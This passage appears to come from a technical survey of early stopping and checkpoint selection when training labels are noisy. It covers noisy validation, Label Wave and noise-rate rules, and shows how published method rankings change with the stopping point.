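This is the conversion needed for Nakkiran and colleagues' noisy test scores, written for accuracy instead of error. Each additional point of clean accuracy changes *A* by 1 − *pK*/(*K* − 1) points, which is positive whenever *p* is below (*K* − 1)/*K*, or 90% for ten classes. Below that rate, the checkpoint with the highest expected noisy accuracy also has the highest clean accuracy.

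With ten classes, 40% noise and a clean accuracy of 80%, the noisy accuracy is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2/9, or 48.9%. A perfect classifier would score 60%. The lower score is harmless in itself, but noise also shrinks differences in accuracy, so a one-point change in clean accuracy changes the noisy score by only 0.56 points. With 5,000 noisy labels, the standard error of the measured score is 0.71 points, equivalent to about 1.3 points of clean accuracy. With 5,000 correct labels, it would be 0.6 points. Matching that precision would take about five times as many noisy labels.

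Choosing between checkpoints is easier than measuring the accuracy of one, because all the checkpoints are scored on the same examples with the same wrong labels. Suppose two checkpoints are equally accurate, but on 5% of the images one is right and the other is wrong. Ignoring images that both get wrong, the standard error of the difference in clean accuracy is 0.46 percentage points when estimated from noisy labels and 0.32 from correct ones. Noise therefore raises the uncertainty of this comparison by less than half, whereas it more than doubles that of a single checkpoint's accuracy.

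### Proofs and experiments

A similar result holds for some less regular kinds of noise, as Chen, Ye and colleagues proved in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021). They assume that label errors depend only on the true class, and that within each class the correct label is more common than any single wrong one. Let $T_{ij}$ be the share of class *i* that carries the label *j*, $C_{ij}$ the share of class *i* that the classifier assigns to *j*, and $\pi_i$ the share of all examples that belong to class *i*. A perfect classifier has a noisy accuracy of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the overall noise rate. Any other classifier falls short of this by

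$$(1-p) - A = \sum_i \pi_i \sum_{j\neq i} (T_{ii}-T_{ij})\,C_{ij}.$$

Mistaking class $i$ for class $j$ lowers expected accuracy on noisy labels by $T_{ii}-T_{ij}$. This difference is positive for every pair of classes, so no classifier can have higher expected accuracy on noisy labels than one that always predicts the clean label. Dividing a classifier's shortfall from that maximum by the smallest difference gives an upper limit on its clean error. Under symmetric noise with balanced classes, all the differences are equal and the limit is exact.

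Chen and colleagues also bounded the sampling error, showing that with 1,000 noisy validation labels there is a 99% chance that the measured noisy accuracy overstates the true noisy accuracy by no more than 4.8 points. They conclude that a small noisy validation set is reliable, but this bound applies to one classifier fixed in advance. To cover all 200 checkpoints of a run at once, the margin must widen to 7.0 points, equivalent to 12.7 points of clean accuracy at 40% symmetric noise. Typical errors are much smaller than these worst-case limits, so the experiments support small validation sets more strongly than the proof does.

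In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues trained a wide residual network for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, after setting aside 5,000 of the 50,000 noisy training examples for validation. The table shows clean test accuracy for standard training, averaged over three runs. The asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10 again mislabels examples as a similar class.

| Dataset and noise | Last epoch | Checkpoint chosen on noisy labels |
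|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 86.3% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% symmetric | 74.2% | 90.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 60% symmetric | 59.2% | 82.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric | 79.5% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% symmetric | 56.0% | 66.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% pair-flip | 51.1% | 54.5% |

These gains are large, but Chen and colleagues did not report peak accuracy, so the table does not show how much better a perfect choice of checkpoint would have been. Their experiment on Clothing1M, whose label errors are real, comes closer to showing this. With standard training, the chosen checkpoint scored 69.0% when they used 14,000 clean validation labels and 69.1% when they used 14,000 noisy ones. But the last epoch was only about one percentage point worse in both cases, so even a poor choice could not have lowered accuracy much.

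*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (Toner and Storkey, 2024) compared noisy and clean validation more widely, using six loss functions on each of ten noisy datasets. Toner and Storkey stopped training after ten epochs without improvement in validation accuracy and restored the best checkpoint. On MNIST with symmetric noise and the usual loss, accuracy was 88.4% with noisy validation, 88.3% with clean validation, and 34.2% without early stopping.

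In 93% of the 60 settings, noisy validation did at least as well as clean validation or their uncertainty intervals overlapped. That criterion is lenient because each interval comes from only three runs. In one setting, noisy validation averaged 53.9% and clean validation 75.1%, but the intervals still overlapped because the noisy results varied by 28 points. Most of the other differences were small, but on CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise and the usual loss, noisy validation scored 4.2 points lower.

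### Where noisy validation can fail

Under pair-flip noise, the better checkpoint is no longer guaranteed to get the better noisy score. At a rate of 40%, a correct prediction matches the noisy label 60% of the time, a prediction of the paired class matches it 40% of the time, and any other prediction never matches it. Suppose that one checkpoint misclassifies 10% of images, never as the paired class, and another misclassifies 25%, always as the paired class. Their noisy accuracies are 54% and 55%, so selection by noisy validation accuracy would pick the second checkpoint, although its true accuracy is 15 points lower. Toner and Storkey proved that symmetric noise below the (*K* − 1)/*K* limit is the only kind that rules out such reversals for every possible set of models.

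Toner and Storkey also produced a reversal in practice. On a dataset with 42% pair-flip noise, they used noisy validation to choose the depth of a decision tree, a model that classifies inputs through a series of yes-or-no tests. The chosen tree's clean accuracy was 18% below the best available. When they trained a neural network on the same data, its noisy and clean accuracies peaked at almost the same epoch. They regard noisy validation's success with the network as unexplained.

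Different mistakes lower noisy accuracy by different amounts, which may partly explain this. When a network starts predicting the paired class where it used to be right, noisy accuracy still falls, but only by 0.16 points for each point of clean accuracy lost at this noise rate. Noisy validation is misleading only if other kinds of mistake become rarer at the same time. This probably happens as a decision tree grows deeper, since shallow trees make many crude mistakes, but it may be uncommon in a network that is already past its peak.

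Input-dependent noise can make noisy validation accuracy misleading even when the average noise rate is low. If annotators label most badly written 7s as 1s, a checkpoint scores higher on the noisy labels by making the same mistake. For their main results, Toner and Storkey assume that noise never changes the most likely label for any input. When they raised the noise rate enough to break this assumption, noisy and clean validation immediately diverged. The assumption is hard to check without correct labels for some of the difficult cases.

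At low noise rates, a short patience can stop training before a second, higher peak, as it would have for some of Stephenson and Lee's image networks. Toner and Storkey warn of this at around 5% noise.

Toner and Storkey's own results may show that short patience does harm at a higher noise rate. On CIFAR-10 with asymmetric noise, full training beat noisy validation with all six losses. With a loss that corrects for the known noise proportions, full training reached 89.6%, noisy validation 84.6% and clean validation 85.4%. Clean validation did almost as badly as noisy validation, so wrong validation labels cannot be the main cause of the gap. The ten-epoch patience limit probably ended training before a later improvement.

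Yuan and colleagues measured how much holding out training data reduces accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise. Standard training with validation-based stopping reached 80.3% accuracy when they held out 5% of the training data, and 77.4% when they held out 30%. A larger validation set made the choice of checkpoint more precise, but every checkpoint was worse because less data was left for training.

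### Stopping at a known noise rate

If a team knows the noise rate, it can stop training when the network's error on the noisy training labels falls to that rate. The reasoning behind this rule, which Song and colleagues proposed, starts from an idealised network that fits every correct label before any wrong one. With 40% noise, such a network would have a training error of exactly 40% when it had learned all the correct labels and memorised no wrong ones. The rule has three steps:

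1. Estimate the noise rate.
2. After each epoch, measure the error against the recorded training labels.
3. Stop when that error is no higher than the estimated noise rate.

Real networks memorise some wrong labels before they have learned the hardest correctly labelled examples, so the rule tends to stop too late. Song and colleagues found that the rule did worse overall than stopping at the lowest error on a clean validation set, and they suggested stopping slightly earlier.

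They did not report how far accuracy at the rule's stopping point falls below the peak. Their method continues training after that point on the examples that the network has consistently fitted, and their published errors are the best test errors of the whole procedure.

The digit experiments of Baygorrea and Gomes did not test this rule, but they allow a rough check. With 40% noise, the training error was 40.9% at epoch 5, so the rule would have stopped training soon afterwards, close to the average best epoch of 4.9. It would have worked much less well with a poor estimate of the noise rate. An estimate of 30%, for example, would have delayed stopping until training accuracy reached 70%. By then, a network that had fitted all the correct labels would also have memorised a quarter of the wrong ones. The digit networks reached 70% between epochs 12 and 20, when their test accuracy was already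 falling.

*Learning Not to Learn in the Presence of Noisy Labels* (2020) proposes a similar rule based on the training loss. The network has an extra output for abstaining. If it gives probability *q* to the recorded label and *r* to abstaining, its loss on that example is −ln(*q* + *r*/λ), where λ is a setting between 1 and the number of classes. Abstaining therefore limits the loss when a label is wrong.

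The rule follows from the loss that a network would have if it knew the true classes but had memorised no errors. Suppose that it gives every true class the same probability *q* and abstains with the remaining 1 − *q*. At noise rate *p*, its average loss is

$$-(1-p)\ln\left(q+\frac{1-q}{\lambda}\right)-p\ln\left(\frac{1-q}{\lambda}\right).$$

Provided that λ is greater than 1/(1 − *p*), the best choice of *q* gives

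$$L^* = -(1-p)\ln(1-p)-p\ln\left(\frac{p}{\lambda-1}\right).$$

The team calculates this value in advance and stops when the training loss reaches it. In the paper's stopping experiments, which use 40% noise and λ = 9.99, the threshold is 1.55. An ordinary ten-class network that always assigned probability 0.6 to the true class and 0.4/9 to each wrong class would have almost the same loss. The rule therefore uses much the same idea as stopping at a known training error, and it also needs the noise rate.

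On MNIST with half of the labels corrupted, the rule stopped after 18 epochs on average and reached 98.0% test accuracy. A validation rule with 6,000 held-out images stopped after 115 epochs and reached 79.7%. The paper does not give the peak accuracy of these runs, so how far accuracy fell below the peak is unknown.

The poor validation result probably owes more to how the validation rule was set up than to the high variance of small validation sets, which is the paper's explanation. At 50% symmetric noise, a fall in clean accuracy from 98% to 80% would lower noisy accuracy by about eight points. That is more than ten times the standard error on 6,000 labels, so variance is unlikely to have hidden it. The paper does not say whether the rule returned to the best checkpoint, so the comparison is weak evidence against noisy validation.

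### Watching for unstable predictions

Label Wave, the method of Yuan and colleagues, needs neither held-out data nor the noise rate. It looks for a change in how stable the network's predictions are:

1. After each epoch, record the predicted class of every training example.
2. Count how many predictions have changed since the previous epoch.
3. Average this count over the last *k* epochs to smooth out fluctuations.
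4. Keep the checkpoint with the lowest average so far, and stop when a set number of epochs have passed without a new low.

The count falls while the network learns what the examples share, and rises when fitting wrong labels starts to change its earlier predictions. The labels affect the count only through training, since the calculation doesn't use them.

On CIFAR-10 with 20% to 80% symmetric noise, the selected checkpoints were on average 0.25 to 0.93 points below peak accuracy. Under input-dependent noise at the same rates, the gap was 0.15 to 0.88 points. With the human labelling errors that Wei and colleagues collected, it was about 0.3 points for the noisiest version of CIFAR-10 and 0.45 for CIFAR-100. On Clothing1M, it was 0.44 points.

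In two of the settings, the selected checkpoints' average accuracy exceeds the average peak accuracy, by 0.30 and 0.36 points. This is impossible if both averages come from the same runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point may reflect variation between runs. The loss in accuracy is still consistently below one point across many kinds of noise and network.

Yuan and colleagues also report that Label Wave gave better models than validation. With 40% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, Label Wave reached 81.6% accuracy, compared with 78.9% for validation on a held-out 20% of the data. Most of this advantage probably came from the additional training data, because peak accuracy was about 79.9% in runs without the held-out data and 81.8% in runs on the full dataset.

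Label Wave depends on a visible rise in instability. Yuan and colleagues state that it does not work when there is very little noise or when strong regularisation prevents the rise, and that early stopping may be unnecessary in those cases. That is often true, but a network with low noise and a better second peak could have a rise that makes Label Wave stop too early, as a validation rule with short patience would.

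### Several rules on the same runs

Baygorrea and Gomes re-implemented Label Wave and compared it with other rules on their digit networks. They split the 10,000 test images in half, gave one half fresh noisy labels to use as validation data, and used the other half to measure clean accuracy. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each rule lost relative to the best epoch under symmetric noise, averaged over ten seeds.

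| Stopping rule | No noise | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last epoch (200) | 0.2 | 12.0 | 30.8 | 52.0 | 66.3 |
| Training loss levels off | 0.8 | 12.1 | 28.9 | 50.2 | 65.1 |
| Peak of statistical complexity | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 31.0 | 60.0 |
| Noisy validation, 5,000 labels | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Noisy validation, 1,000 labels | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Noisy validation, 500 labels | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
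| Label Wave, no smoothing | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Label Wave, three-epoch average | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3.0 |

At noise rates up to 60%, both noisy validation and Label Wave came within a point of peak accuracy. Peak accuracy therefore fairly described what a practitioner could have obtained from these networks, while accuracy at the last epoch was up to 52 points lower. A lead of a few tenths of a point at the peak would still be unreliable, because a stopping rule could lose that much more accuracy on one model than on another.

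At 80% noise, with 500 labels, the standard error of a single checkpoint's estimated clean accuracy would be about 16 points, yet the noisy-validation rule lost only 3.8 points. The checkpoints shared the same validation examples, and accuracy fell so far after the peak that the later epochs could be ruled out even with a rough measurement.

Smoothing Label Wave with a five-epoch average lowered accuracy by 5.6 points at this noise rate, because it delayed stopping by about two epochs when accuracy was already falling quickly. Changing the patience had no effect at any noise rate from 20% to 80%.

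Baygorrea and Gomes studied statistical complexity, which is low when a network spreads its probabilities evenly over the classes or is certain of one class, and highest in between. Its peak worked as a stopping signal up to 40% noise, but came far too late at 60%. A test that used only low noise rates would have made this rule look as good as the others. Waiting for the training loss to level off failed at every noise rate, because by then the network had memorised most of the wrong labels.

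Baygorrea and Gomes also tested the rules under other conditions. The table below gives losses averaged over noise rates, with 1,000 labels for noisy validation and no smoothing for Label Wave. Fashion-MNIST is a dataset of small clothing images in the same format as MNIST.

| Dataset and noise | Last epoch | Noisy validation | Label Wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10–40% pair-flip | 18.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
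| Fashion-MNIST, 20–80% symmetric | 35.7 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 20% and 40% pair-flip | 20.1 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

The pair-flip losses are small, so the reversal that theory permits did not do serious damage here. But an average can hide a larger loss at one noise level. For example, an average loss of 2 points on Fashion-MNIST could come from no loss at 20% pair-flip noise and a loss of 4 points at 40%.

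All these networks had the same two-hidden-layer design, and all the noise was synthetic and depended only on the true class. The comparison also favoured noisy validation in one respect, because the validation examples came from the test set and no training data had to be held out. Baygorrea and Gomes tested neither of the rules that need the noise rate. Yuan and colleagues' results suggest that Label Wave also works on deeper networks and with human labelling errors, but there is no similar comparison for those conditions.

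### Errors shared by training and test labels

All the losses above depend on a test set with correct labels. If the test labels contain errors unrelated to the input, such as symmetric noise, the formula for noisy accuracy applies and the ranking of checkpoints stays the same on average. Errors that follow the same pattern in the training and test sets are more harmful, because a network can learn to reproduce them.

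Suppose that 6% of the test labels are wrong because annotators consistently mistake certain hamsters for mice, and that the training labels contain the same error. An early checkpoint classifies most of these hamsters correctly, while a later one has learned to label them as mice. The figures below are invented.

| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on rightly labelled images | 90% | 89% |
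| Predicts the true class on wrongly labelled images | 80% | 30% |
| Predicts the recorded wrong class on those images | 10% | 60% |
| Measured accuracy | 85.2% | 87.3% |
| True accuracy | 89.4% | 85.5% |

The late checkpoint appears 2.1 points better but is 3.9 points worse. It would also score higher on a noisy validation set from the same source, so agreement between the validation and test scores would be misleading.

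Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in the test sets of ten widely used datasets, then had human reviewers check them. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across these sets, and about 6% in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers commonly use as a test set.

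Northcutt and colleagues also examined whether label errors in the test set could change which model looks best. On ImageNet with corrected labels, the 18-layer ResNet overtook the 50-layer one if the share of test images that originally had wrong labels rose by six percentage points. Larger networks seemed to reproduce the label errors more often. The study compared different models rather than checkpoints of one run, but a checkpoint that has learned more of the annotators' errors would also score misleadingly well on test labels that contain the same kinds of errors.

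The share of wrong test labels limits how large this advantage can be. The measured difference in accuracy between two checkpoints can depart from the true one by at most twice that share, which happens when one checkpoint matches every wrong label and the other predicts the true class on all of those images. Northcutt and colleagues found errors in about 0.5% of CIFAR-10's test labels and nearly 6% of CIFAR-100's. Shared errors could shift a comparison on CIFAR-10 by only about one point, too little to account for a stopping gap of ten points. On CIFAR-100, they could hide a real decline of several points late in training.

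## Published comparisons whose winner depends on the stopping point

Some published tables let readers check directly for ranking reversals. Li and colleagues provided an early example when they reported two accuracies each for DivideMix and its competitors.

### The DivideMix tables

The methods in the table below protect against wrong labels to very different degrees. Standard training has no special protection. Mixup trains on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportions. Co-teaching+ is a version of Co-teaching in which the two networks learn only from examples on which they disagree. M-correction uses each example's loss to estimate how likely its label is to be wrong, adjusts the training loss accordingly, and also applies mixup. The figures are accuracies on CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise. Li and colleagues drew the new labels from all ten classes, so at the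 nominal rates of 20% and 50%, about 18% and 45% of the labels were wrong.

| Method | Peak, 20% noise | Last ten epochs | Gap | Peak, 50% noise | Last ten epochs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 86.8% | 82.7% | 4.1 | 79.4% | 57.9% | 21.5 |
| Co-teaching+ | 89.5% | 88.2% | 1.3 | 85.7% | 84.1% | 1.6 |
| Mixup | 95.6% | 92.3% | 3.3 | 87.1% | 77.6% | 9.5 |
| M-correction | 94.0% | 93.8% | 0.2 | 92.0% | 91.9% | 0.1 |
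| DivideMix | 96.1% | 95.7% | 0.4 | 94.6% | 94.4% | 0.2 |

At 20% noise, mixup leads M-correction by 1.6 points at the peak and trails it by 1.5 at the end of training. M-correction includes mixup, so this comparison comes close to testing whether loss correction improves on mixup alone. Loss correction appears to hurt at the peak but help at the end. At 50% noise, M-correction leads by 4.9 points at the peak and 14.3 at the end, so loss correction appears to help at either stopping point.

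At 50% noise, mixup is 1.4 points ahead of Co-teaching+ at the peak but 6.5 behind at the end of training. At 20%, 80% and 90% noise, mixup leads at both stages. Between the peak and the end, Co-teaching+ lost only 1.6 points at 50% noise, while mixup lost 9.5. At 80% noise, they lost 21.9 and 24.9 points respectively, so both had failed to prevent memorisation and mixup stayed ahead. A reversal is most likely at a noise rate that only one method can withstand.

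These reversals are too large to be explained by the finite test set. At 94% accuracy on 10,000 images, the standard error is about 0.24 points, or 0.34 for the difference between two independent scores. Variation between training runs is harder to rule out, because the tables give no spread across seeds. Several smaller reversals are probably meaningless. For example, on CIFAR-100 at 90% noise, mixup leads Co-teaching+ at the peak (14.6% vs. 13.7%) and trails it at the end (8.1% vs. 8.8%), and neither method is usable at that noise level.

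DivideMix has the highest accuracy in both columns at every noise rate, so the paper's main claim does not depend on the stopping point, but the size of its lead does. At 20% noise on CIFAR-10, DivideMix beats the runner-up by 0.5 points at the peak (mixup) and by 1.9 points at the end (M-correction).

The half-point lead also depends on how many networks make the predictions. DivideMix trains two networks and averages their outputs at test time. When Li and colleagues tested just one of the two, it peaked at 95.2% and ended at 95.0%. Against that version, mixup would have been 0.4 points ahead at the peak and 2.7 behind at the end. In *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2021) scored DivideMix with its first network alone. This makes the comparison with single networks more even, but gives DivideMix a lower figure than Li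 and colleagues' two-network result.

The choice of evaluation point hardly matters when most of the methods resist memorisation. With 40% asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10, the accuracy of standard training fell from 85.0% to 72.3%, but none of the seven specialised methods lost more than 4.1 points. Only P-correction and Iterative-CV changed places, and they were 0.1 points apart at both evaluation points.

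### The same two columns in newer papers

*SelectMix* (2025) reports the same two accuracy columns for 12 training methods, so it can be used to check whether stopping gaps have shrunk since 2020. *XMix* (2026) also proposes a method for noisy labels but does not report both accuracies. SelectMix selects training images whose labels disagree with a model's predictions and blends only those, using partners whose labels are classed as reliable. The comparison also covers standard training and ten other ways of altering or blending images, and the last column is again an average over the final ten epochs. The results below are for five of the methods on CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric noise and on the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, which contains human labelling errors.

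| Method | Peak, 20% noise | Last ten epochs | Gap | Peak, human errors | Last ten epochs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 86.11% | 82.27% | 3.84 | 77.24% | 62.45% | 14.79 |
| Mixup | 91.63% | 87.04% | 4.59 | 82.44% | 68.25% | 14.19 |
| RecursiveMix | 93.49% | 85.05% | 8.44 | 88.57% | 65.71% | 22.86 |
| GuideMix | 93.60% | 84.30% | 9.30 | 87.75% | 67.14% | 20.61 |
| SelectMix | 92.64% | 92.50% | 0.14 | 90.48% | 90.21% | 0.27 |

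At 20% noise, GuideMix is nearly a point ahead of SelectMix at the peak but 8.2 points behind at the end of training. GuideMix also beats ordinary mixup by 2 points at the peak but loses to it by 2.7 at the end. With the noisiest human labels, SelectMix leads at both the peak and the end, but its lead over RecursiveMix grows from 1.9 points to 24.5.

The gap between peak and final accuracy has not shrunk in general. Standard training lost about four points at 20% noise in both papers, and SelectMix's gap is tiny, as were those of M-correction and DivideMix five years earlier. The newer blending methods had larger gaps than ordinary mixup because they raised peak accuracy without preventing memorisation. RecursiveMix's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 45.0% at 60% noise.

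Real labelling errors can also reverse a ranking. On CIFAR-100N, PuzzleMix led SelectMix by 0.7 points at peak accuracy but trailed it by 5.2 at the end of training. On Clothing1M, where standard training lost only 3.5 points between the peak and the end, SelectMix was the most accurate both times, although some of the methods behind it changed order.

Other recent papers report only peak or only last-epoch accuracy, and they differ in which they choose. *XMix* gives a single accuracy per method, and its CIFAR-10 figures for DivideMix match the peaks published in 2020 at all four noise rates. At 20% noise, XMix scores 96.4% and DivideMix 96.1%, a lead smaller than the gap between DivideMix's peak and last-epoch accuracy. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) instead compares loss functions by last-epoch accuracy.

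### What noisy validation would have selected

*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) compared standard training with ten methods for noisy labels on seven medical datasets, using a 50-layer ResNet and three random seeds. It reported peak accuracy, last-epoch accuracy, and accuracy at the epoch selected using noisy validation labels.

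The results below are for PathMNIST, a set of colorectal tissue images in nine classes. The SCE loss adds a second term to the usual loss to make it more tolerant of wrong labels. To create the input-dependent noise, Ma and colleagues trained a classifier on correct labels and used its predictions to decide which wrong label each image was likely to receive.

| Noise | Method | Peak | Noisy validation | Last epochs |
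|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% symmetric | Standard training | 93.8% | 93.0% | 52.3% |
| 50% symmetric | Co-teaching | 92.8% | 87.7% | 82.8% |
| 20% input-dependent | SCE | 95.1% | 95.1% | 87.4% |
| 20% input-dependent | Co-teaching+ | 94.0% | 92.2% | 92.3% |
| 20% input-dependent | DivideMix | 96.1% | 92.9% | 90.3% |

With 50% symmetric noise, Co-teaching beats standard training by 30.5 points at the end of training. When the stopping point is chosen on noisy validation data, which requires no correct labels, standard training comes out 5.3 points ahead. That lead is uncertain, since Co-teaching's validation-selected accuracy had a standard deviation of 5 points over the three seeds, but Co-teaching's large advantage has disappeared. A hospital that had to train for the full schedule would therefore have a strong reason to use Co-teaching, while one that could stop on noisy validation data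 would probably do at least as well with standard training.

With 20% input-dependent noise, DivideMix had the highest peak score of all 11 methods, SCE scored highest at the checkpoint selected by noisy validation, and Co-teaching+ scored highest at the end of training. DivideMix lost 3.3 points between its peak and the checkpoint that noisy validation selected, while SCE lost almost nothing. Comparing only peak scores ignores this difference in how easily each method's best checkpoint can be found.

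Ma and colleagues ranked the methods overall by their average score over the last five epochs, which favours methods that do not decline. Some of their conclusions would have been the same with any score. On DermaMNIST, a set of skin-lesion images with very unequal class sizes, standard training beat Co-teaching by 6 to 7 points at all three evaluation points when 20% of the labels were wrong. Correctly labelled images of rare conditions often have high loss, so Co-teaching discarded every correctly labelled example of two rare classes early in training. It then never recognised either class, so choosing a different checkpoint would not have helped.

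At 50% noise on the same images, Ma and colleagues conclude that methods of this kind overtake standard training. For Co-teaching, this conclusion depends on the last epochs, when it led by 10.2 points. It led by 0.4 at the peak and trailed by 0.3 with noisy validation. The evidence is stronger for DISC, which also corrects some of the labels it rejects. It led by 2.3 points at the peak, 2.2 with noisy validation and 12.8 in the last epochs.

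Small differences in this benchmark deserve little weight. A few of the validation-selected accuracies are higher than the corresponding peak accuracies, so either the runs differed or the tables contain errors. For DivideMix on a dataset of blood cells, the validation-selected accuracy is 90.5% and the peak is 85.0%.

### Text classifiers without clean validation labels

The reversals so far come from existing tables, but Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) ran new experiments in *Weaker Than You Think* to test how much the performance of weakly supervised methods depends on the data used for model selection. In weakly supervised learning, cheap sources such as keyword rules supply the training labels. A rule might mark every film review containing "great" as positive, and so mislabel "a great disappointment". Many published methods used correctly labelled validation examples for decisions that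 included when to stop training.

Zhu and colleagues used eight English datasets for tasks such as identifying the topic of a news story, the sentiment of a review or the names in a sentence. All the models started from RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. The team compared ordinary training on the weak labels with four specialised methods, under three conditions for model selection:

- **Clean validation.** The validation examples had correct labels, as in earlier work.
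- **Weak validation.** The same rules that labelled the training data also labelled the validation data.
- **No validation.** The team picked five sets of hyperparameters at random. Two of the specialised methods need validation data during training, so the team could not run them in this condition.

They measured success relative to the weak labels themselves. If *P* is a model's test score and *P*_WL is the score that the rules would get on the test set, the relative gain is

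$$G = \frac{P-P_{WL}}{P_{WL}}.$$

A model that scores 77% where the rules score 70% has a gain of 10%. A gain of zero means the team could have used the rules directly instead of training a model.

Every method beat the weak labels when validation used clean labels, some of the specialised ones by a clear margin. With weak validation labels, all the methods barely beat the weak labels, and the selected models were no better than those with random hyperparameters. The earlier finding that the methods could learn from weak labels alone therefore depended on having some correct labels.

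This appears to contradict the results of Chen and colleagues and of Toner and Storkey, who found that noisy validation usually works well for images. The type of label error probably explains much of the difference. Most of the image experiments used errors that depended only on the true class, whereas a keyword rule makes the same mistake on every sentence that contains the keyword. A model that copies the rules exactly therefore gets a perfect score on weak validation labels. Zhu and colleagues also used the validation data to choose hyperparameters, so their experiment cannot show how much of the lost gain was due to stopping at the wrong moment.

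The team next trained RoBERTa directly on the clean validation set, which beat all the weakly supervised methods in almost every case. The validation sets were often large, with 12,000 examples for one news dataset, so the team repeated the comparison with far fewer. The weakly supervised methods' scores typically levelled off at about 30 clean validation examples per class. COSINE, one of the best of these methods, beat direct training when there were fewer than five clean examples per class. With ten, training on the clean examples by updating only a small set of added weights beat COSINE on three of the four text-classification datasets.

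In named entity recognition, direct training on clean sentences overtook COSINE with 50 sentences on CoNLL-03 and with 400 on OntoNotes, where 400 sentences are only 0.3% of the weakly labelled data that COSINE used. Zhu and colleagues trained the direct models without early stopping. They fixed the hyperparameters in advance, trained for 6,000 steps and evaluated the model at the last step.

This comparison could be unfair to the specialised methods, which never trained on the clean examples, so Zhu and colleagues let them continue training on those examples as well. Even with only five clean examples per class, the specialised methods could barely beat ordinary training on the weak labels followed by ordinary training on the clean ones. Most of their apparent advantage had come from comparing them with baselines that made poor use of the same clean labels.

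*Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (2022), an earlier study with the same first author, found that existing methods for handling label noise did not always improve BERT, an older pretrained language model, and sometimes made it worse. A plausible reason is that a pretrained model can classify well before it has memorised many wrong labels. If training stops at that point, a method that mainly delays memorisation can add little.

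### Advantages during training and at convergence

The stopping point can also change the explanation for why a method works. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training algorithm that computes each update at nearby weights where the loss is higher. Researchers usually attribute its success to training ending in a flat region, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024), in *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?*, pointed out that SAM's largest gains come with noisy labels, and that its accuracy in that setting peaks long before the loss converges. The flatness of the region where training would eventually end therefore cannot be the main explanation for the gain at the peak.

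Baek and colleagues looked at what SAM does earlier in training. In a linear model, it provably gives correctly labelled examples more influence on the updates. The same happens in deep networks, but removing this effect did not visibly reduce accuracy. They attributed the benefit to SAM's influence on how the network's output responds to changes in its weights, and forms of regularisation that imitate this influence with less compute recovered most of the gain. SAM still beat ordinary training, so their analysis changes the explanation for its advantage but not the ranking.

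Adversarial training provides a close parallel to the noisy-label reversals. It aims to make networks resist small, deliberately chosen changes to their inputs by training them on images altered at each step to raise the loss. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that accuracy on altered test images peaks partway through training and then declines, while accuracy on altered training images keeps improving. Standard adversarial training with early stopping matched the gains of almost all the more elaborate methods that researchers had since proposed.

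In both adversarial training and learning with noisy labels, test performance declines late in training, which can make a simple baseline look weak. The causes may differ, because adversarial training shows this decline even without deliberately corrupted labels. In that setting, the memorised fraction has no direct counterpart, and a rule that stops training at the known noise rate would make no sense. The adversarial training result supports the general warning about baselines trained for too long, but it does not show how large stopping gaps are under label noise.

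### A benchmark in which the fixed budget won

Early stopping can also make models worse. Sierra, McLean and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible and Extensible Framework for Benchmarking Competing Risks Survival Models*, compared models that predict when a patient will die and from which cause. In a side experiment, they trained two neural networks, DeSurv and DeepHit, on data from 1,936 breast cancer patients, both for a fixed 300 epochs and with early stopping at a patience of 20 epochs. They did not add label noise.

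The Brier scores in the table are squared differences between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes, so lower is better. The other measures describe how well the model ranks patients by risk, and higher is better. All figures are averages over five train-test splits.

| Measure | DeSurv, 300 epochs | DeepHit, 300 epochs | DeSurv, early stopping | DeepHit, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
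| Brier score at five years | 0.129 | 0.131 | 0.147 | 0.135 |
| Brier score over the whole period | 0.152 | 0.156 | 0.184 | 0.163 |
| Ranking at five years (AUC) | 0.738 | 0.728 | 0.699 | 0.718 |
| Overall ranking (Uno's C-index) | 0.641 | 0.624 | 0.609 | 0.607 |
| Overall ranking (Antolini's C-index) | 0.679 | 0.626 | 0.651 | 0.669 |

Training for a fixed 300 epochs gave a better average than early stopping in nine of the ten comparisons. DeSurv beat DeepHit on all five measures after 300 epochs, but DeepHit won on four of them with early stopping.

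The evidence for this reversal is weak. With early stopping, the approximate 95% interval for DeSurv's Brier score over the whole period ran from 0.128 to 0.239, which suggests that it did very badly on at least one split. If we compare medians instead of averages, DeSurv is ahead on that measure again (0.156 versus 0.163), and DeepHit leads on only three of the five measures.

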